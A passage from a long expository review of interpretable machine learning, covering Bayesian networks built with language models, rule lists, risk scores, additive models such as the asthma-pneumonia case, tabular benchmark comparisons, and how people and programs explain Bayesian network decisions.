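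Li and Russo assembled new graphs at random from CauseNet, a collection of causal relations, instead of using published ones. A model may still have read about each relation separately, but for many users that is an advantage. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that only remembers facts can still save time on the familiar part. The risk is that users will assume it is equally accurate on the new part.

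### Is such a network still transparent?

The arrows and tables in a finished network mean the same thing wherever they came from. A reader can trace the paths from group to decision, work out a prediction and test the implied independences on new records. In Lipton's terms, using a language model to build the network need not affect simulatability or decomposability, but it does reduce algorithmic transparency. A user can look up the test that led PC to delete an edge, but when a language model gives an arrow a confidence of 0.95, the user can only ask the model why, and the answer comes from the same black box and may not describe what produced the number.

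Good predictions don't show that the arrows are right either. Xu and Corter had a language model extract a graph of concepts from the reference answers to an exam. When they shuffled the reference answers, the new graph and the original shared only 21% of their combined arrows. With no reference answers, the overlap was 28%. Yet the networks predicted students' mistakes about equally well, with F1 between 0.75 and 0.77.

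A soft prior makes part of the problem visible, because a program can report how many of each arrow's points come from the data and how many from the prior. In the example where A and B matched in 60 of 100 records, the arrow scored −0.3 from the data and +1.4 from the prior, so it would disappear without the language model. An auditor of the bank would need this breakdown, because an arrow from group to decision might reflect the bank's own records or only what people have written about other banks.

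## Which other transparent models can be learned, and do they predict as well as black boxes?

A full Bayesian network describes how all its variables depend on one another, but many users want to predict only one outcome, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a patient is in danger. For this, a program can learn several other kinds of model that people can read, without having to determine the direction of any arrow. Accuracy is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare the predictions with what happened instead of relying on a disputed reference graph.

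### Bayesian network classifiers

The simplest Bayesian network for predicting one variable is naive Bayes. The outcome, usually called the class, is the only parent of every input, and no arrows join the inputs to one another. Since the graph is always the same, the program only has to fill in the tables by counting. It then predicts with:

P(class | inputs) ∝ P(class) × product over all inputs of P(input | class)

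This graph implies that the inputs are independent once the class is known, which is seldom true. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers default, and a debt warning appears for 80% of those who default and 20% of those who repay. One warning raises the probability of default from 50% to 80%. If the same warning is recorded twice, once from the bank and once from a credit agency, naive Bayes counts the second as new evidence and raises the probability to 94%.

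Tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), which Nir Friedman, Dan Geiger and Moises Goldszmidt published in 1997, lets each input have one other input as a parent besides the class. An arrow between the two warnings would keep the probability at 80%. The program chooses these arrows with the Chow-Liu method, but it measures the mutual information between inputs within each class and averages the results. Later versions allow more parents per input or average the predictions of many small networks.

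An ordinary structure-learning program can predict worse than naive Bayes, even though it can choose any graph. A score such as BIC depends on how well the graph fits all the variables jointly. With 40 inputs, the fit to the inputs can outweigh the fit to the class, so the program may leave out an arrow that matters for the prediction.

Transparent models are usually compared with ensembles of decision trees. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown from a random sample of the records. Boosted trees are small trees added one at a time, each correcting some of the errors that remain. Both are black boxes in practice, because nobody can understand hundreds of trees at once. In 2006, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compared ten learning methods on 11 problems. Boosted trees and random forests were among the best, and naive Bayes was among the worst.

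Bayesian network classifiers that allow several parents per input have done better. In 2018, François Petitjean and colleagues reported that these networks could outperform random forests, though only on categorical data, if the program estimated the table rows with little data more carefully. But random forests are no longer the strongest ensembles, and each extra parent makes the tables longer and harder to read.

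### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, learned this one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
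2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Older programs, such as CART from 1984, build trees and lists greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at each step. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped to develop the rule list, objects that this can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). The program that found the list above, CORELS, instead looks for the list with the lowest value of:

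share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every list would take too long, since 100 candidate rules can form about 9 billion different lists of five. CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to discard many lists at once:

1. Remember the best complete list found so far.
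2. Add a rule to a partial list and count its mistakes on the people it already covers. Later rules never apply to these people, so the mistakes are permanent. Together with the cost of the rules, they give a lower limit for every list that begins this way.
3. If this limit is higher than the total for the best list, discard the partial list and all its extensions.
4. Continue until no partial lists remain.

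Suppose the best list so far has two rules and an error rate of 31%, for a total of 0.33. A partial list of three rules has already misclassified 31% of all the people, so no list that begins with it can have a total below 0.34. CORELS discards it and avoids checking 9,312 lists of five rules. It also ignores rules that cover too few people to offset the 0.01 that each rule adds to the total, and when partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, it extends only the most accurate.

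When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no other list built from the candidate rules has a lower total. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data. The proof applies only to the training records, the candidate rules and the chosen λ, so it does not guarantee accuracy for new people. Angelino and colleagues warn that the rules are not causal and that policymakers should not treat them as such.

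The same approach works for decision trees. Once the first question has divided the records, the best tree consists of the best smaller tree for each part, so a program can search each part separately. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) describes such a search, which ends with a proof that the tree is optimal. There are more trees than lists, so later methods take shortcuts. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses the errors of a tree ensemble to guess how accurate a small tree could be on each part. If the guess is too low, the search may discard the best tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a faster search that may return a tree that is only nearly optimal.

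### Risk scores

Doctors and criminologists have long used scoring sheets on which a person adds up a few whole numbers. A program called RiskSLIM learned this one, which Rudin uses as an example, to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
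| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)) converts the total score into a risk. Someone aged 22 with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance offence, scores two points, so their risk is 73%. Another point would raise it to 88%.

A simple way to make such a sheet is to fit a logistic regression, which gives each item a decimal weight, and then round the weights to whole numbers. Rounding often reduces accuracy, because a weight of 0.4 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.6 becomes 1. RiskSLIM instead searches over whole-number weights directly and penalizes each item it includes. It also uses branch and bound. To get a lower limit on the error, it replaces the curved error function with flat surfaces that lie beneath it, and adds more surfaces where the approximation is poor.

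### Additive models

Rules and points treat everyone within a band alike, so a scoring sheet might not distinguish between ages 25 and 39. A generalised additive model instead gives each variable its own curve:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not. A reader can look at one graph per variable and add up the heights to get a prediction. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line.

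One way to learn the curves is to build them from short, smooth pieces and penalise roughness. Another way, boosting, works as follows:

1. Start with flat curves.
2. Choose one variable, fit a very small tree to the remaining errors using only that variable, and add a fraction of the result to its curve.
3. Do the same for each of the other variables, then repeat the cycle until predictions for separate records stop improving.

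The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular additive model. Many additive models also include terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. A program can first fit the curves for single variables, then rank the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and add the best ones.

The curves are visible but may still be hard to check. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise terms in models such as EBM often have such irregular contours and sharp bumps that an expert cannot compare them with existing knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

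### Asthma and pneumonia

An additive model of patients with pneumonia shows why someone might want to read the curves. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

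The project also tried a program that learned rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

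The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

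About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project, about 11% of whom had died. The records had 46 variables, and the program kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, but a doctor could correct this by deleting or redrawing just the asthma term.

Other curves raised similar doubts. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received care sooner. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the records contained no values in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

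The table gives the AUROC for this dataset and for a larger one used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. LogitBoost is a method for boosting trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
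| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest score on the first task and practically tied with LogitBoost on the second. The original neural networks aren't in the table, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model.

A comparison like this cannot reveal the asthma problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model scored higher if it treated asthma as protective. The records did not include this treatment, so it was a latent variable on the path from asthma to survival. Doctors could see from the curve that something was wrong, but they needed medical knowledge to explain it.

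### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues that when the data are in a table and the variables are meaningful, such as age or the number of prior arrests, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simple ones. She says people are wrong to assume that a transparent model must be less accurate.

Her best-known example compares the rule list for arrests with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On new records from Broward County, the rule lists found by CORELS were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of the forms would have at least one.

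But the tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues' stronger evidence is that their rule lists also matched random forests, both on this task and in predicting whether New York police would find a weapon when they stopped someone.

Rudin's explanation is that many datasets have a large number of almost equally accurate models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the best:

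error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

If the set is large, some of its members are probably simple. For example, if a wavy curve fits the data well and every curve close to it fits almost as well, one of those nearby curves is likely to be smoother. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved, the most important being that the simple models can closely approximate the complex ones.

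The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also argues. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently, and a model given only those facts can't predict both correctly. Noise makes a complex model more likely to fit accidents of the training data, so its user has to simplify it. Noise also hides small differences in accuracy. If two models are right about 70% of the time, a test on 1,000 people measures each one's accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a half-point advantage would be hard to detect.

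Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers often compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. Breiman was thinking of linear models and CART trees when he came to believe that accuracy required complexity. Programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, so CART's weaknesses do not show that trees in general are inaccurate.

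Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Engineers who read the simple models found false assumptions and mistakes in the data, and correcting these helped more than changing the algorithm.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, repeats a rule of thumb for judging whether this applies to a particular dataset. If many different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, a simple model that performs as well probably exists.

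### What the benchmarks show

Before 2025, the evidence mostly supported Rudin's view. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets, and found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more records and more variables, though this advantage had shrunk over the years. But the review covers only papers published by November 2024, and most of the neural networks in those papers were simple, older ones.

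Pretrained tabular networks, a new kind of black box, have since taken the lead. Such a network learns from a huge number of tables, most or all of them artificial. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the others without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that one such network processes 1,000 training rows in about two seconds.

The artificial tables often come from structures much like Bayesian networks. In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program draws a random DAG, calculates each node from its parents with a random function, then turns some nodes into columns and hides the rest. Improving only the artificial data raised their network's rating by 228 points on regression problems. The finished network does not give the user a graph of the new table.

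The main public comparison is *TabArena* (2025), which uses 51 real datasets. It rates methods on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Cheng and colleagues give the ratings of 99 entries as of October 2026, and the table below shows some of them. Its last column shows the average percentage by which a user could cut a method's error by switching to the best method for each dataset.

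| Method | All 51 datasets | Predicting a category (38) | Predicting a number (13) | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5, pretrained network | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM, additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
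| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The last four rows show tuned models that average several versions. Averaging can make an EBM harder to read. A single tuned EBM, without averaging, has a rating of 1,220.

According to these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets. But a win counts the same whatever its margin, and judging by the last column, the margins are usually modest. As a rough guide, if the best method on a dataset had an error of 10%, LightGBM's would be about 12.1% and the additive model's about 12.6%. The additive model was also better overall than the random forest. It did much worse at predicting numbers, although only 13 datasets tested this, too few for a precise rating.

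The pretrained networks are a bigger problem for Rudin's argument. Kumo-Tabular should beat the additive model on about 98% of datasets, and in the same rough example its error would be about 10.5%. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and cannot do so. The benchmark does not separate out noisy problems, so she may still be right about the noisiest ones. But it shows that a transparent model can predict less well than the best black box even when the columns are meaningful.

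It also shows a weakness in the rule of thumb. Someone who tried only boosted trees, random forests and additive models would often have found similar results and concluded that accuracy could barely be improved, but the pretrained networks reduced the error further.

The networks' lead may be smaller in practice than on TabArena. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods or new groups. Kumo-Tabular should beat the best boosted trees on about 95% of TabArena's classification problems, but only about 80% of BeyondArena's. BeyondArena does not include an EBM.

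Additive models may lose less accuracy than boosted trees when new records differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with smooth curves and pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed a region of the data from training and tested only on that region. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's predictions deteriorated less than those of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method.

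They measured this with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. The additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, but two datasets account for much of that average, and the median difference was 0.12. The additive model also includes every pair of variables, so with the 46 variables in the pneumonia data, a reader would have to check 1,035 surfaces instead of ten.

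None of the 99 entries on TabArena is a Bayesian network, a rule list, a risk score or a single decision tree. The benchmark therefore allows a fairly precise estimate of how much accuracy a user loses by choosing an additive model, but no estimate for a Bayesian network. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task, which would show the loss in each case.

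A pretrained network can also produce a transparent model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table and directly returns the curves of an additive model. A user can check the curves but not how the network produced them.

### Learned programs

The models described so far predict one column of a table. A computer program can describe more complicated things, such as the rules of a game, and programmers can read and edit it. One way to learn a program is to combine simple operations into short programs, keep those that fit the data best and change them slightly to make new candidates. But even ten operations form 100 million sequences of eight, so this kind of search alone is practical only for short programs. A language model can narrow the search by suggesting plausible code.

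Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, did this for Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Their system, OneLife, works as follows:

1. A language model plays the game once. It knows what kind of game it is, but not the specific rules.
2. For each change between one moment and the next, a language model writes a short "law" in the programming language Python. The law has a condition for when it applies and an effect, which gives probabilities for what happens next.
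3. OneLife gives each law a weight and adjusts the weights so that the laws together make the observed changes as probable as possible.

When several laws apply to the same thing, OneLife combines them with:

P(outcome) ∝ product over the laws of (the law's probability for the outcome)^weight

Suppose a zombie can move towards the player or away. A good law gives these moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while a mistaken law gives 0.1 and 0.9. If both laws have a weight of 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so OneLife predicts a move towards the player with a probability of 31%. If training reduces the mistaken law's weight to zero, the probability rises to 80%.

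In *One Life to Learn*, Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick out the true next state of the game from alternatives that broke a rule, for example by including a tool made without the materials. OneLife did better than PoE-World, a strong earlier method, on 16 of 23 scenarios. But it ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when PoE-World's method set the weights and 8.5% for a random model. The main comparison does not include a neural network trained to predict the game, so we can't tell from it whether readable laws are less accurate than a black box.

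OneLife also depends on named inputs. Crafter normally shows the player an image, but Khan and colleagues rebuilt it so that the program receives a list of objects with labelled properties, such as a zombie's position or the amount of wood the player has.

### Images, text and open-ended tasks

Without such labels, transparent models have far fewer meaningful inputs. A photograph may contain a million pixels, and the brightness of any one means almost nothing by itself, so a rule or curve for each pixel would be hard to interpret even if it predicted well. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep neural networks are generally the best models when data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

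Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and her account of noise offers a reason. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so a more complex model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. Open-ended tasks, such as writing software or holding a conversation, are even harder for transparent models because the output is a long series of choices rather than one label or number. No rule list, additive model or Bayesian network comes close to a large language model on these tasks.

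Concept-based models are a possible exception for images. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape. A simpler model then identifies the species from these estimates alone. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that were estimated wrongly. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues reported that such models were competitive with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes a similar claim for networks that compare an image with stored examples and for networks that keep different concepts separate.

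These results show that an image model can have readable parts without losing much accuracy. But only the last step, from concepts to answer, is transparent in Rudin's sense. A neural network still finds the beak in the pixels, and a user who doubts its estimate has to check the photograph. People also have to choose the concepts and label examples of them before training, which is practical for birds but much harder for a task as broad as conversation.

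## Can people and programs inspect a learned network?

Anyone who knows what the variables mean can read the arrows and tables of a small Bayesian network, but it is harder to see how those tables turn a patient's test results into a diagnosis. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) say that the networks clearly represent how variables depend on one another, but warn that inference is hard to interpret for people unfamiliar with probabilistic reasoning. They cite Daphne Koller's view that such models have an intermediate degree of interpretability. A program can do the arithmetic if the network is simple enough, and it can sometimes prove that a rule holds in every possible case.

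### Reasoning against the arrows

Researchers often demonstrate explanation methods on Asia, a small network about a chest clinic that Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. A visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risks of lung cancer and bronchitis. A node called "tuberculosis or cancer" is true if the patient has either disease. Arrows run from it to the X-ray result and to shortness of breath, and another arrow runs from bronchitis to shortness of breath.

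*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses the Asia network to show that people can reason along the arrows, against them, or between two causes of the same effect. The table gives an example of each, calculated from the network's standard probabilities.

| What the doctor knows | Chance of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| The patient smokes | 10% |
| The X-ray is abnormal | 49% |
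| The X-ray is abnormal and the patient has tuberculosis | 5.5% |
| The X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis | 53% |

The second row follows an arrow from cause to effect, and the doctor can read the number directly from a table. The third row goes backwards, from the X-ray to its possible causes, so the doctor has to weigh lung cancer against tuberculosis and false alarms. In the fourth row, tuberculosis explains the abnormal X-ray completely, and the chance of cancer falls back to where it started. No arrow joins tuberculosis to lung cancer, so a reader who looked only at direct connections would not expect a tuberculosis test to change the chance of cancer by more than 40 percentage points.

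### Ways to explain an answer

Researchers have proposed many ways to explain such results. The table applies four of them to the patient in the last row above, who has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis.

| Method | Explanation for this patient |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Either a smoker's lung cancer has shown up on the X-ray (48%), or the patient has no cancer and the X-ray is a false alarm (47%). |
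| Argument tree | The X-ray is abnormal, so the patient probably has tuberculosis or cancer. It is not tuberculosis, so it is probably cancer. |
| Levels of evidence | Level 1: the findings support cancer. Level 2: they do so through "tuberculosis or cancer". Level 3: they raise the chance of that node being true from 6% to 53%. |
| Text | The patient most probably smokes, has lung cancer and bronchitis, and is short of breath. |

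Each method can mislead. The argument sounds almost conclusive, although the chance of cancer is only 53%. The text describes the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables, so it mentions bronchitis and shortness of breath even though nobody has checked for either. That combination has a probability of only about 26%.

Derks and de Waal describe a way to leave out such details. Suppose the only evidence is that the patient is short of breath. For each possible explanation, a program divides the probability of this symptom if the explanation is true by its probability if the explanation is false. The ratio is 6.1 for bronchitis and 1.7 for smoking. No combination of variables has a higher ratio than bronchitis alone, so the program gives bronchitis as the explanation and does not mention smoking.

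They also recommend a measure called the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same if the user learned more. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy only when the chance of lung cancer is at least 50%. After the abnormal X-ray it is 49%, so the doctor would not order a biopsy. But there is a 91% chance that a perfectly reliable test would rule out tuberculosis, which would raise the chance of cancer to 53% and change the decision. The same-decision probability is only 9%, so it makes sense to test for tuberculosis before deciding.

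### Do the explanations help people?

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide case and explanations of the four kinds in the table. Eight participants had never heard of Bayesian networks, and only three claimed basic knowledge of them. The participants rated the network itself and the scenarios easiest to understand, and 11 said the network gave the most insight. Eleven found the levels of evidence the most confusing, and 13 could not draw any conclusion from them.

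This modestly supports the idea that people find the bare network clear. But the study recorded only whether participants thought they understood, not whether their conclusions were right. Participants also complained that nobody had explained the arrows or percentages, which suggests that some liked the diagram without fully understanding it. The homicide network came from work on the scenario method, so the comparison may have favoured scenarios.

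Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) tested a newer kind of written explanation in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*. Their program traces the paths by which evidence affects the variable of interest, estimates how much each path changes the odds, and describes the strongest ones step by step. It also decides which findings to present together. In the Asia network, ruling out tuberculosis does not by itself change the chance of cancer, but after an abnormal X-ray it raises that chance from 49% to 53%, so the program puts both findings in one argument.

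Sevilla and colleagues compared their text with the levels of evidence and with a plain statement of the probabilities before and after the evidence. They recruited 25 people from computer science and engineering and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The participants saw examples from the Asia network and rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand | Times preferred |
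|---|---|---|---|
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |
| Before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Levels of evidence | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |

The factor arguments clearly scored best on understanding, but their lead over the plain statement on ease was not statistically significant. These scores are also opinions, and they come from engineers rather than doctors. The strengths in the text are approximate. On seven networks with 5 to 37 variables, the probabilities implied by the arguments differed from those of a standard inference method by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their method for networks of about 20 variables because it becomes slow on larger ones.

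A more recent study, *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), did test whether people gave correct answers. In it, 240 people saw causal graphs about education and monetary policy. Half of them also read a direct description of each graph, and the other half read a story containing the same facts. Each person answered six questions about topics such as common causes and which variables to hold fixed. The average score was 87.9% with the description and 91.5% with the story, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis.

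The scores suggest that people with little training can answer questions about a causal graph if it comes with a good explanation. Since everyone saw both a graph and a text, the study didn't measure how well people would do with the graph alone. In a separate set of interviews, Deng and colleagues watched 24 people use graphs, descriptions and stories freely. All 24 used the graph or its numbers to get an overview, but 20 turned to the description to check details. One participant explained that an arrow did not show whether an effect was positive or negative. Seventeen mentioned difficulties such as not being able to tell from the arrows which of several paths to the same outcome mattered most.

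None of these three studies used a network learned from data or asked participants to find a wrong arrow. They show that people can benefit from a correct graph. An auditor of a learned network has the harder task of finding its errors.

### When a clear model hides a mistake

The best evidence on noticing mistakes comes from a simpler type of model, the linear model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a linear model's help. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The predictions were the same for everyone in almost every case.

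As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions. The model's price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. Surprisingly, in three of the experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who saw a black box.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights |
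|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed most of the problem. The participants were members of the public, and a linear model is not a Bayesian network, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a network displays even more numbers, so the same distraction seems plausible.

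The experiments also provide evidence in favour of transparency. The researchers chose the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights to find where it would fail. They had time to study the whole model, whereas the participants were judging one apartment after another. Doctors similarly found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model by examining its curves rather than individual predictions. A clear model may therefore be more useful to an auditor than to someone who must use it to decide quickly.

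Even experts can misread charts that summarise how a model works. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 professionals at Microsoft used such charts. The charts helped some notice missing data, but many trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered them to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion.

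### When a program can calculate the answer

A program inspecting a learned network may run out of time or memory. Exact inference is NP-hard in general, but its difficulty for a particular network depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are.

A standard method puts the variables into overlapping clusters and joins the clusters in a tree, called a jointree. Each variable must share a cluster with all its parents, and if it appears in two clusters, it must also appear in every cluster between them. The program calculates a table for each cluster and passes summaries along the tree. A cluster of k yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2ᵏ entries, so the largest cluster accounts for most of the computation.

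The width of a jointree is the number of variables in its largest cluster, minus one. The treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any of its jointrees. Asia has a treewidth of 2, because clusters of three variables are enough. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) gives approximate widths for five larger networks. The last column of the table assumes every variable is yes-or-no.

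| Network | Variables | Width | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| emdec6g | 168 | 7 | 256 |
| win95pts | 76 | 9 | 1,024 |
| tcc4e | 98 | 10 | 2,048 |
| cpcs54 | 54 | 14 | 32,768 |
| andes | 223 | 18 | 524,288 |

The smallest network, cpcs54, needs a table 128 times as large as emdec6g, which has three times as many variables.

Limiting the number of parents, as many learning programs do, makes the tables easier to read but doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. Suppose the variables form a 20-by-20 grid, with arrows into each variable from the one directly above it and the one directly to its left. No variable has more than two parents, but the treewidth is at least 20. In a 100-by-100 grid it is at least 100, and exact inference by this method is infeasible. Some learning programs therefore limit the treewidth itself, although this may exclude the network that fits the data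 best.

If the treewidth is too high, a program can use approximate inference. One popular method applies Pearl's message passing to graphs with several paths between nodes, but the messages may never converge. Approximate answers are often good enough for predictions, but they can't prove that a rule always holds.

### Turning a network into a decision diagram

Many questions about a classifier are about its decisions rather than its probabilities. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) convert, or "compile", a network into a decision diagram, a flow chart that gives exactly the same yes-or-no decisions.

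Suppose a university wants to admit applicants who will probably graduate. It uses a naive Bayes network with three inputs: the entrance exam, school grades and membership of group A or B, which is a protected attribute. Half of its past students graduated, and the (fictitious) tables are:

| Input | Among graduates | Among others |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 80% | 20% |
| Good grades | 80% | 40% |
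| Group A | 60% | 40% |

The network then gives these chances of graduating:

| Exam | Grades | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | good | 92% | 84% |
| passed | poor | 67% | 47% |
| failed | good | 43% | 25% |
| failed | poor | 11% | 5% |

The university admits anyone with a chance of at least 50%. To compile the network, a program could start with a full tree that asks about the exam, then grades, then group. This tree contains seven questions. The program then merges branches that lead to the same decisions whatever the remaining answers are. For example, nobody who fails the exam reaches 50%, so that whole branch becomes "reject". Three questions remain:

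1. Did the applicant pass the exam? If not, reject. If so, go to question 2.
2. Are the applicant's grades good? If so, admit. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is the applicant in group A? If so, admit. If not, reject.

The diagram makes it easy to find sufficient reasons for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does if any value is removed from the set.

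| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| passed, good grades, group A | admit | passed and good grades; or passed and group A |
| passed, poor grades, group B | reject | poor grades and group B |
| failed, good grades, group A | reject | failed |

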